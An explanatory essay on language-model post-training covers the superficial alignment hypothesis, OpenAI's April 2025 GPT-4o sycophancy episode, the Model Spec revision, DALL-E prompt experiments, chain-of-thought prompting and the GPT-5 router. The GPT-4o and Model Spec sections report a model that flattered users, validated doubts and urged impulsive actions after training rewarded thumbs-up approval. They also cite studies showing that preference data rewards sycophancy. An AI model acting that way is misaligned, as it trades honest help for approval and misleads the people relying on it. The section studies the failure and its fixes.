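OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had suggested that tuning works so well because it "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts. Tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, which OpenAI thought was too little to teach the model much that was new. If so, tuning would raise S, the score people get from ordinary requests, and leave B, the best score anyone could get, about the same.

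Several of InstructGPT's results fit the view that tuning drew out abilities the model already had. A good few-shot prompt recovered some of the gain without any tuning. On one question about a piece of code, GPT-3 gave an answer about half the time, so it had the ability but didn't use it reliably. The tuned model could follow instructions in French although more than 96% of the tuning data was in English. Tuning's small share of the computing power is weaker evidence, because a small amount of training can in principle teach something important. The figure is also from 2022, and developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning.

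In *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023), Zhou and colleagues named the idea the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that tuning teaches it which format and style to use with people. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. On 300 prompts, people judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%.

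The 43% also means that people preferred GPT-4 in most cases, and GPT-4 was probably a stronger model before any tuning. Readers' overall preferences are also a poor test of a claim about ability. If tuning mainly changes style, and readers respond strongly to style, 1,000 examples will look nearly sufficient in a preference test even if more would have improved accuracy.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues took text written by tuned models and checked which token the untuned versions would have chosen at each point. The untuned model's first choice was the same for more than three-quarters of the tokens. Most of the differences were stylistic, such as connecting phrases and safety warnings. With a system prompt and three well-written examples, untuned models came close to their tuned versions.

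Research in 2025 moved on to reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and the reward doesn't depend on human preferences. Yue and colleagues examined whether such training gives models reasoning abilities beyond those of the base model. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The tuned models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but with many attempts, often hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them.

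A little arithmetic explains how that can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An untuned model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will almost always fail a user who asks once, but it has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise the success rate from 2% to 60% on that problem and lower it from 2% to zero on another. The user gets a much better tool, although it can solve slightly fewer problems even with many attempts.

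The strongest contrary evidence came from *ProRL* (2025). Liu and colleagues at Nvidia continued reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on a more varied set of tasks. Their model, with only 1.5 billion weights, solved some problems that the untuned version failed no matter how many attempts it had. So the result Yue and colleagues found may reflect short training more than a general limit on training. Neither paper studied preference tuning, and a labeller's ranking provides less information about how to solve a hard problem than a checked solution does.

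*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make the hypothesis precise by measuring how much added information a model needs to reach a given score on a task. The measure is the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach that score. After the original training, models could reach high scores, but the program could be gigabytes long. Further training shortened it by several orders of magnitude, often to a few kilobytes.

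This seems to me the most useful way to think about OpenAI's old claim.

Someone who types one line into a chat box can't use an ability that takes gigabytes of data to bring out. "Unlocks" is a roughly accurate term for what preference tuning did as OpenAI practised it in 2022, though the drops in benchmark scores show that tuning can also make some abilities harder to reach. The term would not accurately describe everything developers now do after the original training.

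### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The reward model for InstructGPT learned from the judgments of paid labellers. Once ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI could also draw on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

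This behaviour is usually called *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge it. The compliments were less serious than the updated model's other behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison cites as a favourite example a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and encouraged a $30,000 investment.

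OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, some for whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful and others for whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory, fresher data and a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

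OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to the signals, but an invented example shows how such a shift can work. Suppose the speaker shows ChatGPT a weak draft of the toast. An honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the honest reply scores 0.4 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and the thumbs-up signal 0.4, the flattering reply scores slightly higher, at 0.72 against 0.68. With β at 0.1, the exact solution given earlier makes the odds of flattery about 80 times higher than they were with the main signal alone.

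How much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### What the tests showed and missed

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. It then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by ratings and patterns of use, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and severe harms rather than problems such as flattery.

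Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. If training rewards a model for approval, a test that measures approval will tend to show that training succeeded, and it cannot identify answers that people like but should not have received. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence not based on a score.

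The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which by its account reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. A company can change a system prompt in an evening, but replacing the model takes longer, and retraining it takes longer still.

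OpenAI then changed its release approval process so that behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, can block a launch even when the A/B results are good. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to offer a choice of default personalities because one default could not suit 500 million weekly users.

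### Approval now and approval on reflection

A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of an answer moments after reading it. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a toast may be delighted on Friday to hear that it is hilarious, then wish on Saturday, when the room stays silent, that the model had warned them about the second joke. Both reactions are the user's own, but only the first reaches the developer, because ChatGPT has no button for rating the answer after the toast has been given.

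OpenAI's two sources of feedback, labellers and users, have opposite weaknesses. A labeller can compare several answers calmly, with written instructions, but has to guess what the user wanted. Users know what they wanted, but they have a stake in the answer and may not be able to judge its quality, especially when they have asked for an assessment of their own work.

Flattery can sway labellers too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed a set of human preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People and reward models sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one. So removing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training would have reduced sycophancy but not eliminated it.

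Waiting longer before asking users for feedback may not be enough. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that replaced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with return visits could therefore still reward sycophancy.

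Ouyang and colleagues noted a related problem in 2022. A customer building a product might want to maximise the time people spend on it, which those people may not want.

Developers still have reason to consider what users like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Some of the people who protested may have thought carefully about what they valued in the model. Warmth can be part of what a person wants on reflection, but developers cannot tell from a rating whether the user liked warmth or flattery.

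Measurements after the rollback suggest that training can reduce sycophancy considerably. In OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a test for sycophantic answers and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early measurements of real traffic, such answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they cover the kind of flattery it had learned to look for. Cheng and colleagues measured a subtler behavior, whether a model takes the user's side in a dispute, and a model could improve on one measure without improving on the other.

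### The Model Spec of October 2026

When OpenAI released the April update, its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI said it aimed to make models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness "the foundation of this approach".

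OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that because models now take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. A new subsection explains how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example in which a user asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, having told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant. The model should write the message without revealing the pregnancy, since most people would understand that she wants it kept private even though she doesn't say so.

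*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage closest to the GPT-4o affair, which concerns reflection. The passage warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that privately decides what a person really wants, which would be paternalistic. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not act as if they had already decided not to send it.

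This puts the judgment back with the user, which is sensible when the model may be wrong about them. But the model must still decide when to raise a doubt, which is difficult because doing so for every email would be tiresome and never doing so would repeat the old failure. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and offer little help with hard cases. Overall, Mowshowitz finds the document similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

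The Spec also lets users ask for a particular perspective, but according to Newsroom America, the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. Most of the detailed style rules are gone, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. Flattery is partly a matter of style, so a model will have to distinguish a preference for a friendly tone from a preference for agreement, which was impossible from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

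Whether training can instil this is a separate question. In OpenAI's own evaluations of compliance with the Spec, published before the October revision, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, above older models. OpenAI expected some of this improvement because it had trained the older models before the Spec reached its later form. The scores cover many kinds of behaviour, so they do not show how often a model flatters. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version and is testing other training methods to teach the values behind it.

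## Writing prompts: the DALL-E experiments

Preference tuning made models respond better to short, plain requests, but two people using the same model can still get very different results because they write different prompts. Developers also replace their models often, and a prompt that suited the old model may not get the most out of the new one. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of a better model depends on people changing how they write prompts. They used DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, two OpenAI models that turn a written prompt into an image, and analysed nearly 37,000 prompts from 3,750 people in two experiments. They preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

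### A picture to copy and a logo to design

In December 2023, the researchers hired people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to copy one of 15 pictures as closely as possible. The pictures were business images, graphic designs and photographs of buildings. In mid-2025, the researchers asked a new group to design a logo from one of 15 short briefs. One brief was for a fictional family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley on its beer labels.

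Both groups worked on the same screen, which resembled ChatGPT and showed the picture or brief beside the participant's earlier attempts. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Each participant earned $4, plus $8 if their best image scored in the top fifth. The models had no memory of earlier prompts, so participants had to describe the whole image each time and couldn't just write "now make the basket red".

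The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three systems and did not say which:

- DALL-E 2, which received the prompt as written.
- DALL-E 3 with its normal rewriting. GPT-4 rewrote each prompt, usually adding detail, before the image model received it.
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone.

OpenAI's API had no way to turn off the rewriting, so the hidden instruction was necessary, but it only partly worked. In a preprint with the same title, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 still changed 59% of these prompts, though the changes were much smaller than in the normal system. Below, "DALL-E 3" alone means this version with reduced rewriting.

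The researchers scored the copies with CLIP, a neural network that represents an image as a list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists, and the score (cosine similarity) is close to 1 when two lists nearly match. The same prompt produces a different image each time, so they generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores.

Because a logo has no target to match, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared logos two at a time and picked the one that better met the brief. It made nearly 21 million comparisons. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, to estimate each logo's strength from its wins and losses. InstructGPT's reward model is based on the same formula.

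### Running old prompts on the new model

People with DALL-E 3 got better results in both tasks. Their prompts were also about a quarter longer, but DALL-E 3 might have done just as well with short ones. To test this, Jahani and colleagues reran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 and the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

Write Q(model, prompts) for the average quality of the images that a model makes from a set of prompts. The total gain from the upgrade is then

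Q(DALL-E 3, new prompts) − Q(DALL-E 2, old prompts),

where "old" prompts come from DALL-E 2 users and "new" prompts from DALL-E 3 users. This splits into two differences:

model part = Q(DALL-E 3, old prompts) − Q(DALL-E 2, old prompts)

prompting part = Q(DALL-E 3, new prompts) − Q(DALL-E 3, old prompts)

The model part is the gain people would get from using the better model with the same prompts. The prompting part is the additional gain from changing their prompts. Different people wrote the two sets of prompts, but random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled.

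| | Copying a picture (cosine similarity) | Designing a logo (Bradley–Terry strength) |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Model part | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (93%) |
| Prompting part | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.058 (7%) |
| Effect of new prompts on DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not significant) | −0.0125 (not significant) |

The parts don't add up exactly because the researchers estimated each of them separately.

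The last row of the table shows that DALL-E 3 users' prompts gave no measurable benefit on DALL-E 2. The extra detail in those prompts helped only with a model that could use it, which rules out the explanation that these users had just become better at describing pictures.

The preprint includes some of the prompts. To recreate a picture of a woman shopping during the pandemic, one participant listed her blond hair, surgical mask, black gloves, white T-shirt and red basket full of groceries, and got a close match. Another asked for a stock photo of a woman with groceries during the pandemic, specified only the black gloves, and got a much poorer match. The two participants may have had different models, so these prompts only illustrate what useful detail looks like.

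"Half" is a rough figure. The part of the copying gain due to prompting has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% interval of very roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total gain. The researchers had listed the replay among possible further analyses for the first experiment, not among its main preregistered hypotheses. The total gain in copying was small, at 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 for logos. A logo with an advantage of 0.81 in strength wins about 69% of its comparisons.

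The upgrade helped most where copying scores were lowest, adding about 0.022 at the bottom of the range and about half as much at the top. The gain from writing prompts differently did not vary detectably across the range, so it was not confined to a few experts.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in Columbia Business School's *Better AI Doesn't Always Mean Better Outcomes* that ordinary users improved rapidly through trial and error. In the preprint, Jahani and colleagues compare each participant's first score with their best, and the best of ten attempts will usually beat the first even if nobody has learned anything. A better sign of learning is that the difference in prompt length between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 users grew over successive attempts in the copying task.

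### Why prompting mattered less for logos

Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tasks. A copy has one right answer, and the model may get any detail missing from the prompt wrong. Participants could also see the target next to their own image, which made Norman's gulf of evaluation unusually narrow. They knew what to fix when, for example, the basket came out the wrong color.

Many different logos would have satisfied the brewery. Its brief also listed the required elements in words, so a participant who pasted it into the prompt had already conveyed nearly everything the judge would look for. Asking for a round border or a darker green would produce a different logo, but not necessarily one that met the brief better.

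The percentages exaggerate the contrast, however. Prompting contributed about 0.09 standard deviations for copying and 0.04 for logos, while the model contributed about 0.10 and 0.53. The two tasks use different scales, so the comparison is loose, but prompting's share fell to 7% for logos mainly because DALL-E 3 was so much better at them than DALL-E 2. Lettering may be one reason, as DALL-E 2 was notoriously bad at spelling.

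The experiments also differed in ways unrelated to the task. They took place 18 months apart, and 31% of the people in the copying experiment had never used GPT, compared with 10% in the logo experiment. Another concern is that GPT-4.1 nano judged the logos, and a small model may miss improvements that a client would notice. Jahani and colleagues also asked people to rate about 19,000 pairs of logos, but for some briefs the raters' agreement was no better than chance. The researchers took this as a reason to rely on the model, since human ratings would have been unstable too.

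More importantly, the brewery's owners did not exist, so there were no preferences beyond the brief for participants to discover. Someone designing a logo for their own brewery may have a fairly definite picture in mind, so their task is partly to copy an image that exists only in their head.

### How much effort is worthwhile?

Jahani and colleagues also describe the user's side of the problem with a formula:

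quality = 1 − e^(−θsx).

Here θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill at writing prompts (both between 0 and 1), and x is the effort the user puts in. More effort always improves quality, but each unit improves it less than the one before, and quality can't exceed 1, which represents a perfect copy.

Each unit of effort costs k, so the user wants to maximise quality minus kx. It makes sense to continue as long as another unit adds more quality than it costs. The user should therefore stop when θs × e^(−θsx) = k, which gives

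optimal effort = (1/θs) ln(θs/k)

and a final quality of 1 − k/(θs).

Suppose a user with a skill of 0.5 moves from a model with a capacity of 0.4 to one with a capacity of 0.8. The table shows what happens when the penalty for effort is low (k = 0.05) and when it is high (k = 0.15).

| | Cheap effort | Expensive effort |
|---|---|---|
| Old model: optimal effort | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Old model: quality | 0.75 | 0.25 |
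| New model with the old effort: quality | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| New model: optimal effort | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| New model: quality | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Model part | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Prompting part | −0.06 | +0.19 |

When prompting takes a lot of effort, the user gets so little from the old model that it is hardly worth trying. The new model makes it worthwhile, and prompting accounts for half the gain, as it did in the copying experiment. When prompting takes little effort, the user already does well with the old model. With the new one they stop sooner, giving up a little quality to save time, so prompting's contribution to the gain is negative.

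In general, optimal effort falls as capacity rises once θs is greater than e × k (e ≈ 2.72), which is when the user's final quality passes 63%. Jahani and colleagues assume that k is close to zero because trying another prompt takes little time. On that assumption, nearly every user is past this point, and people with DALL-E 3 should have put in less effort than people with DALL-E 2, but they wrote longer prompts.

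Jahani and colleagues overlook this in their 2025 preprint. They state that optimal effort rises with capacity, and they describe the prompting part as a gain even though their expression for it turns negative when θs exceeds e × k. In the published version, they write only that optimal effort "may change", and they add in an endnote that the formula is illustrative and does not literally represent either task.

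They also give a second formula, without a ceiling, for open-ended tasks:

quality = ln(1 + (θ + s)x).

Optimal effort is now 1/k − 1/(θ + s), which always rises with capacity. For a small improvement in the model, prompting's share of the gain is k/(θ + s). That share is small when effort is not burdensome (low k), which fits the logo result well. These formulas do not explain the longer prompts in the copying task, which does have a ceiling.

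Prompt length is an imperfect measure of effort, and the bonus gave participants a reason to keep trying longer than they normally would. The replay also suggests a more basic problem with the first formula, which assumes that extra effort improves the result on any model. The longer prompts written for DALL-E 3 did not measurably improve DALL-E 2's images. A formula in which capacity sets the maximum quality, such as quality = θ(1 − e^(−sx)), might be more realistic. Optimal effort would then be (1/s) ln(θs/k), which rises with capacity because a detailed prompt improves results more on a better model. None of this affects the measured split between model and prompting, which comes from comparing averages and does not depend on any formula.

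### When GPT-4 rewrote the prompt

Software could perhaps write longer prompts for DALL-E 3 so that people don't have to learn to, and OpenAI had built this into the product. *DEsignBench* (2023), an early exploration of DALL-E 3, found that longer and more detailed prompts generally led to better images. It also recommended telling ChatGPT to repeat a prompt verbatim if the user wanted to make a controlled change to only a few words.

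The copying experiment shows how much that exception can matter. DALL-E 3 users with normal rewriting still beat DALL-E 2 users by 0.0069, but Jahani and colleagues calculate that rewriting removed 58% of the gain from the upgrade (95% interval: 40% to 76%). In logo design, rewriting increased the gain by 3.2%, but the interval runs from −5.6% to 12.1%, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. GPT-4 also changed many prompts in the group meant to have no rewriting, so both results compare more rewriting with less. Turning rewriting off completely might have made a bigger difference.

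GPT-4 could not see the picture that the participant was trying to copy. When the researchers inspected the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 often added details or changed the wording in ways that did not suit the task. If a prompt mentions a woman with a shopping basket, for example, a rewriter might add a sunlit supermarket aisle, which would make the image richer but less like the original. Such additions are more acceptable when the task is to design a logo from a brief, because there is no picture to match.

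Another test in the preprint supports this explanation. Jahani and colleagues showed the target pictures to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and asked it to write prompts for copying them. On the easiest picture, its prompts scored 0.944 on average, compared with 0.892 for the participants' prompts. Its average on its worst picture (0.734) was also higher than the participants' average on theirs (0.669). So a model could write very good prompts for DALL-E when it knew the goal. In ordinary use, though, a rewriter usually can't see the target because it is in the user's head.

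Participants did not know that their prompts were being rewritten. Someone who removed a detail and then saw it return could not have found out why, and might have drawn the wrong lesson about how to write the next prompt. The API returned the rewritten text and the researchers stored it, but they did not show it to participants or test whether doing so would have helped.

Other automatic methods try to protect the user's intent explicitly. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (2026) deals with companies that want to move a working prompt from one model to another. Its method freezes the part of the prompt that states the task and its constraints, and lets the software change only the structure and the output format. The objective also penalizes the risk of breaking something that used to work. This is a sensible precaution, but it requires a prompt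 that somebody has already checked, which a person typing a request for the first time doesn't have.

### Newer models and other interfaces

OpenAI has since replaced both image models. In March 2025, three months before the logo experiment, it switched image generation in ChatGPT from DALL-E 3 to GPT-4o. Users can now attach a picture instead of describing it, which makes the copying task much easier, and they can ask for one correction at a time. Jahani and colleagues removed the model's memory to isolate the effect of each prompt, so their estimates may not apply to a normal conversation. They also studied only one upgrade, on one kind of screen, in sessions of less than half an hour.

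In Columbia Business School's article, David Holtz, one of the researchers, compares prompting to managing people, each of whom needs a slightly different approach. He recommends that organisations keep updating how they use AI as the models change. The article gives the example of a company that uses AI to sort customer complaints. Sorting has right answers, so it resembles copying a picture more than designing a logo, but the experiments included no text tasks. A current language model may also need much less help from the prompt than DALL-E 3 did.

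The interface can help people express what they want without asking them to write better prompts, for example by generating visible controls suited to a rough first request. *Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (Drosos, Williams and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 16 people who wanted explanations of spreadsheet formulas, code or text. The participants preferred the generated controls to a fixed list of options and found it easier to give context, but they still had trouble predicting how a given control would affect the answer. The study was small, and it is better evidence of how the controls felt to use than of how good the final explanations were.

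*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that responds to a request by building a small interactive page for the task instead of writing a chat reply. People generally preferred these pages to chat, but that preference, like ratings of chat answers, does not show that the pages brought them closer to what they wanted.

A model can also spell out what a prompt implies, as GPT-4 did for DALL-E 3, but show the user the longer version before acting on it. For the retirement toast, it might propose "about three minutes, affectionate, suitable for colleagues and family", and the speaker could delete "colleagues" if none were coming. Users who read the text could easily catch a wrong guess, but it would not show them what the model had failed to guess. A menu of tones and lengths has the same weakness. The model could instead ask what Taylor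 plans to do after retiring and provide a blank field for the answer, which would be more likely to bring up the golf.

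## Step-by-step reasoning: from a prompt phrase to a ChatGPT default

A model can get a clear request wrong because it answers too soon. In 2022, researchers found that people could often prevent this by prompting the model to write out its reasoning first. Developers have since trained models to do this unprompted. Reasoning takes time and computing power, so product makers have to decide how much users get by default.

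### Why writing the steps helps

Suppose a caterer brings 12 trays of 15 pastries to Taylor's party. The guests eat two-thirds of them, and then 14 people take two each home. How many are left? A model that answers straight away has to produce "32" as its first word. With a chain of thought, it can write something like this:

```
12 × 15 = 180 pastries
two-thirds eaten leaves 180 ÷ 3 = 60
14 × 2 = 28 taken home
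60 − 28 = 32 left
```

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces the next token. If the model gives the answer first, all four calculations have to fit within that limit. Once it has written "180", the number is part of the text and the next calculation can start from it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that an idealised network that writes out enough steps can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Complexity theorists believe that a network that answers immediately can solve only a much narrower class of problems.

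A chain can also carry a mistake forward. If each of the four steps is right 95% of the time and the model never corrects itself, the final answer is right only about 81% of the time.

### Worked examples and a five-word phrase

Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight example problems before each new question, as in an ordinary few-shot prompt, but spelled out the reasoning in each example. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the largest PaLM model's accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, slightly better than a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for such problems. Models with fewer than about 10 billion weights did not benefit, and often wrote fluent chains of reasoning that made no sense.

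Wei and colleagues also checked whether the content of the steps mattered. In one test, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra tokens but no intermediate results. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither did better than an ordinary prompt, so the gain apparently came from having intermediate results to use when answering.

A few months later, Kojima and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were optional. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 went from 10.4% to 40.7%. The wording made a large difference on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems:

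| Phrase added to the question | Correct on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

A published score can fall far below what a model can do. With plain questions, text-davinci-002 scored about 10% on GSM8K, but it could reach 40% when five words were added to the prompt. Ordinary users had no reason to guess the phrase and could not look it up until someone published it.

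### Training the habit into the model

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made the phrase largely unnecessary because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering. In the general method for problems with a checkable answer, the model writes many solutions, software checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition on the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

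The Chinese company DeepSeek published more detail in January 2025. It rewarded its R1-Zero model only for correct answers and correct formatting. Accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The chains also grew much longer, and the model began going back over its earlier steps without having been shown examples of this. A model that catches its own mistakes can do much better than the 81% in the pastry calculation.

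Asking a model with built-in reasoning to think step by step adds little. In the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond to eight models, 25 times for each prompt. Compared with asking for a direct answer, asking for reasoning raised the average scores of o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3 points and lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 3. It also made these reasoning models take 20 to 80% longer. Models without built-in reasoning gained more, up to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but some became less consistent and answered fewer questions correctly on all 25 attempts. Many of them also wrote out steps unless told not to, and the explicit request helped less when they were free to do so.

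GPQA Diamond is a narrow test, and the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. But the 2026 research on worked solutions discussed earlier, such as *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, supports the same conclusion, since strong reasoning models gained little from being shown how to reason.

Many questions don't need a chain of thought. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, direct answers were almost as accurate as those with a chain of thought unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. A product that reasoned step by step about every question would make people wait for many answers that were no better.

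### How the GPT-5 router chose

By mid-2025, ChatGPT's subscribers had to pick from a list of models whose names gave little indication of which ones reasoned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the menu a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it replaced most of the menu with what its *Model Release Notes* call "a single auto-switching system". Paying users could still select the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking.

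GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models that included a fast main model, a slower reasoning model and smaller versions of both. A separate piece of software, the *router*, sent each message to one of them. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the router chose based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether it needed tools, and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". So for a time, users could switch models with a phrase similar to Kojima's.

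OpenAI did not publish the router's rule, but the trade-off is easy to write down. Reasoning is worth using when

v × g > w × t + c.

Here g is the increase in the chance of a good answer, v is what a good answer is worth to the user, t is the extra waiting time in minutes, w is the cost of each minute, and c is the extra computing cost.

Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit. If reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 90%, and a correct answer is worth $20, the expected gain is $6. That is more than the combined cost of the tenant's two-minute wait ($1) and the computing ($0.10). Someone who wants a synonym for "delicious" might gain half a cent. These numbers are invented, and a router has no such figures. It has to predict the gain in accuracy, g, before either model has answered. The prompt may not show the value of a correct answer, v, since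 a tenant due in court and a mildly curious student can type the same question.

OpenAI trained the router on signals that included how often users switched models, which answers they preferred, and the measured correctness of answers. The first two are forms of user approval, which had already misled the company in the GPT-4o update that April.

### Reasoning for people who had not asked for it

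GPT-5's launch went badly. Altman wrote on X the next day that the router had been down for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Users also resented losing control over which model they got, and some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, told Goldman that making routing work was "very nontrivial". The researcher suspected, but could not confirm, that ChatGPT sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined answers that did not quite agree.

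Other critics blamed the model. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. The router's failure makes the two complaints hard to separate, because someone who got only the fast model on the first day could not have judged the reasoning model.

Within a week, OpenAI added a choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* quotes Altman's prediction that "most users will want Auto" and comments that when a router fails, the user has to deal with the complexity it was meant to hide.

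Even so, the router brought reasoning to many more people. Altman reported shortly after the launch that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and that the share among Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, had risen from 7% to 24%.

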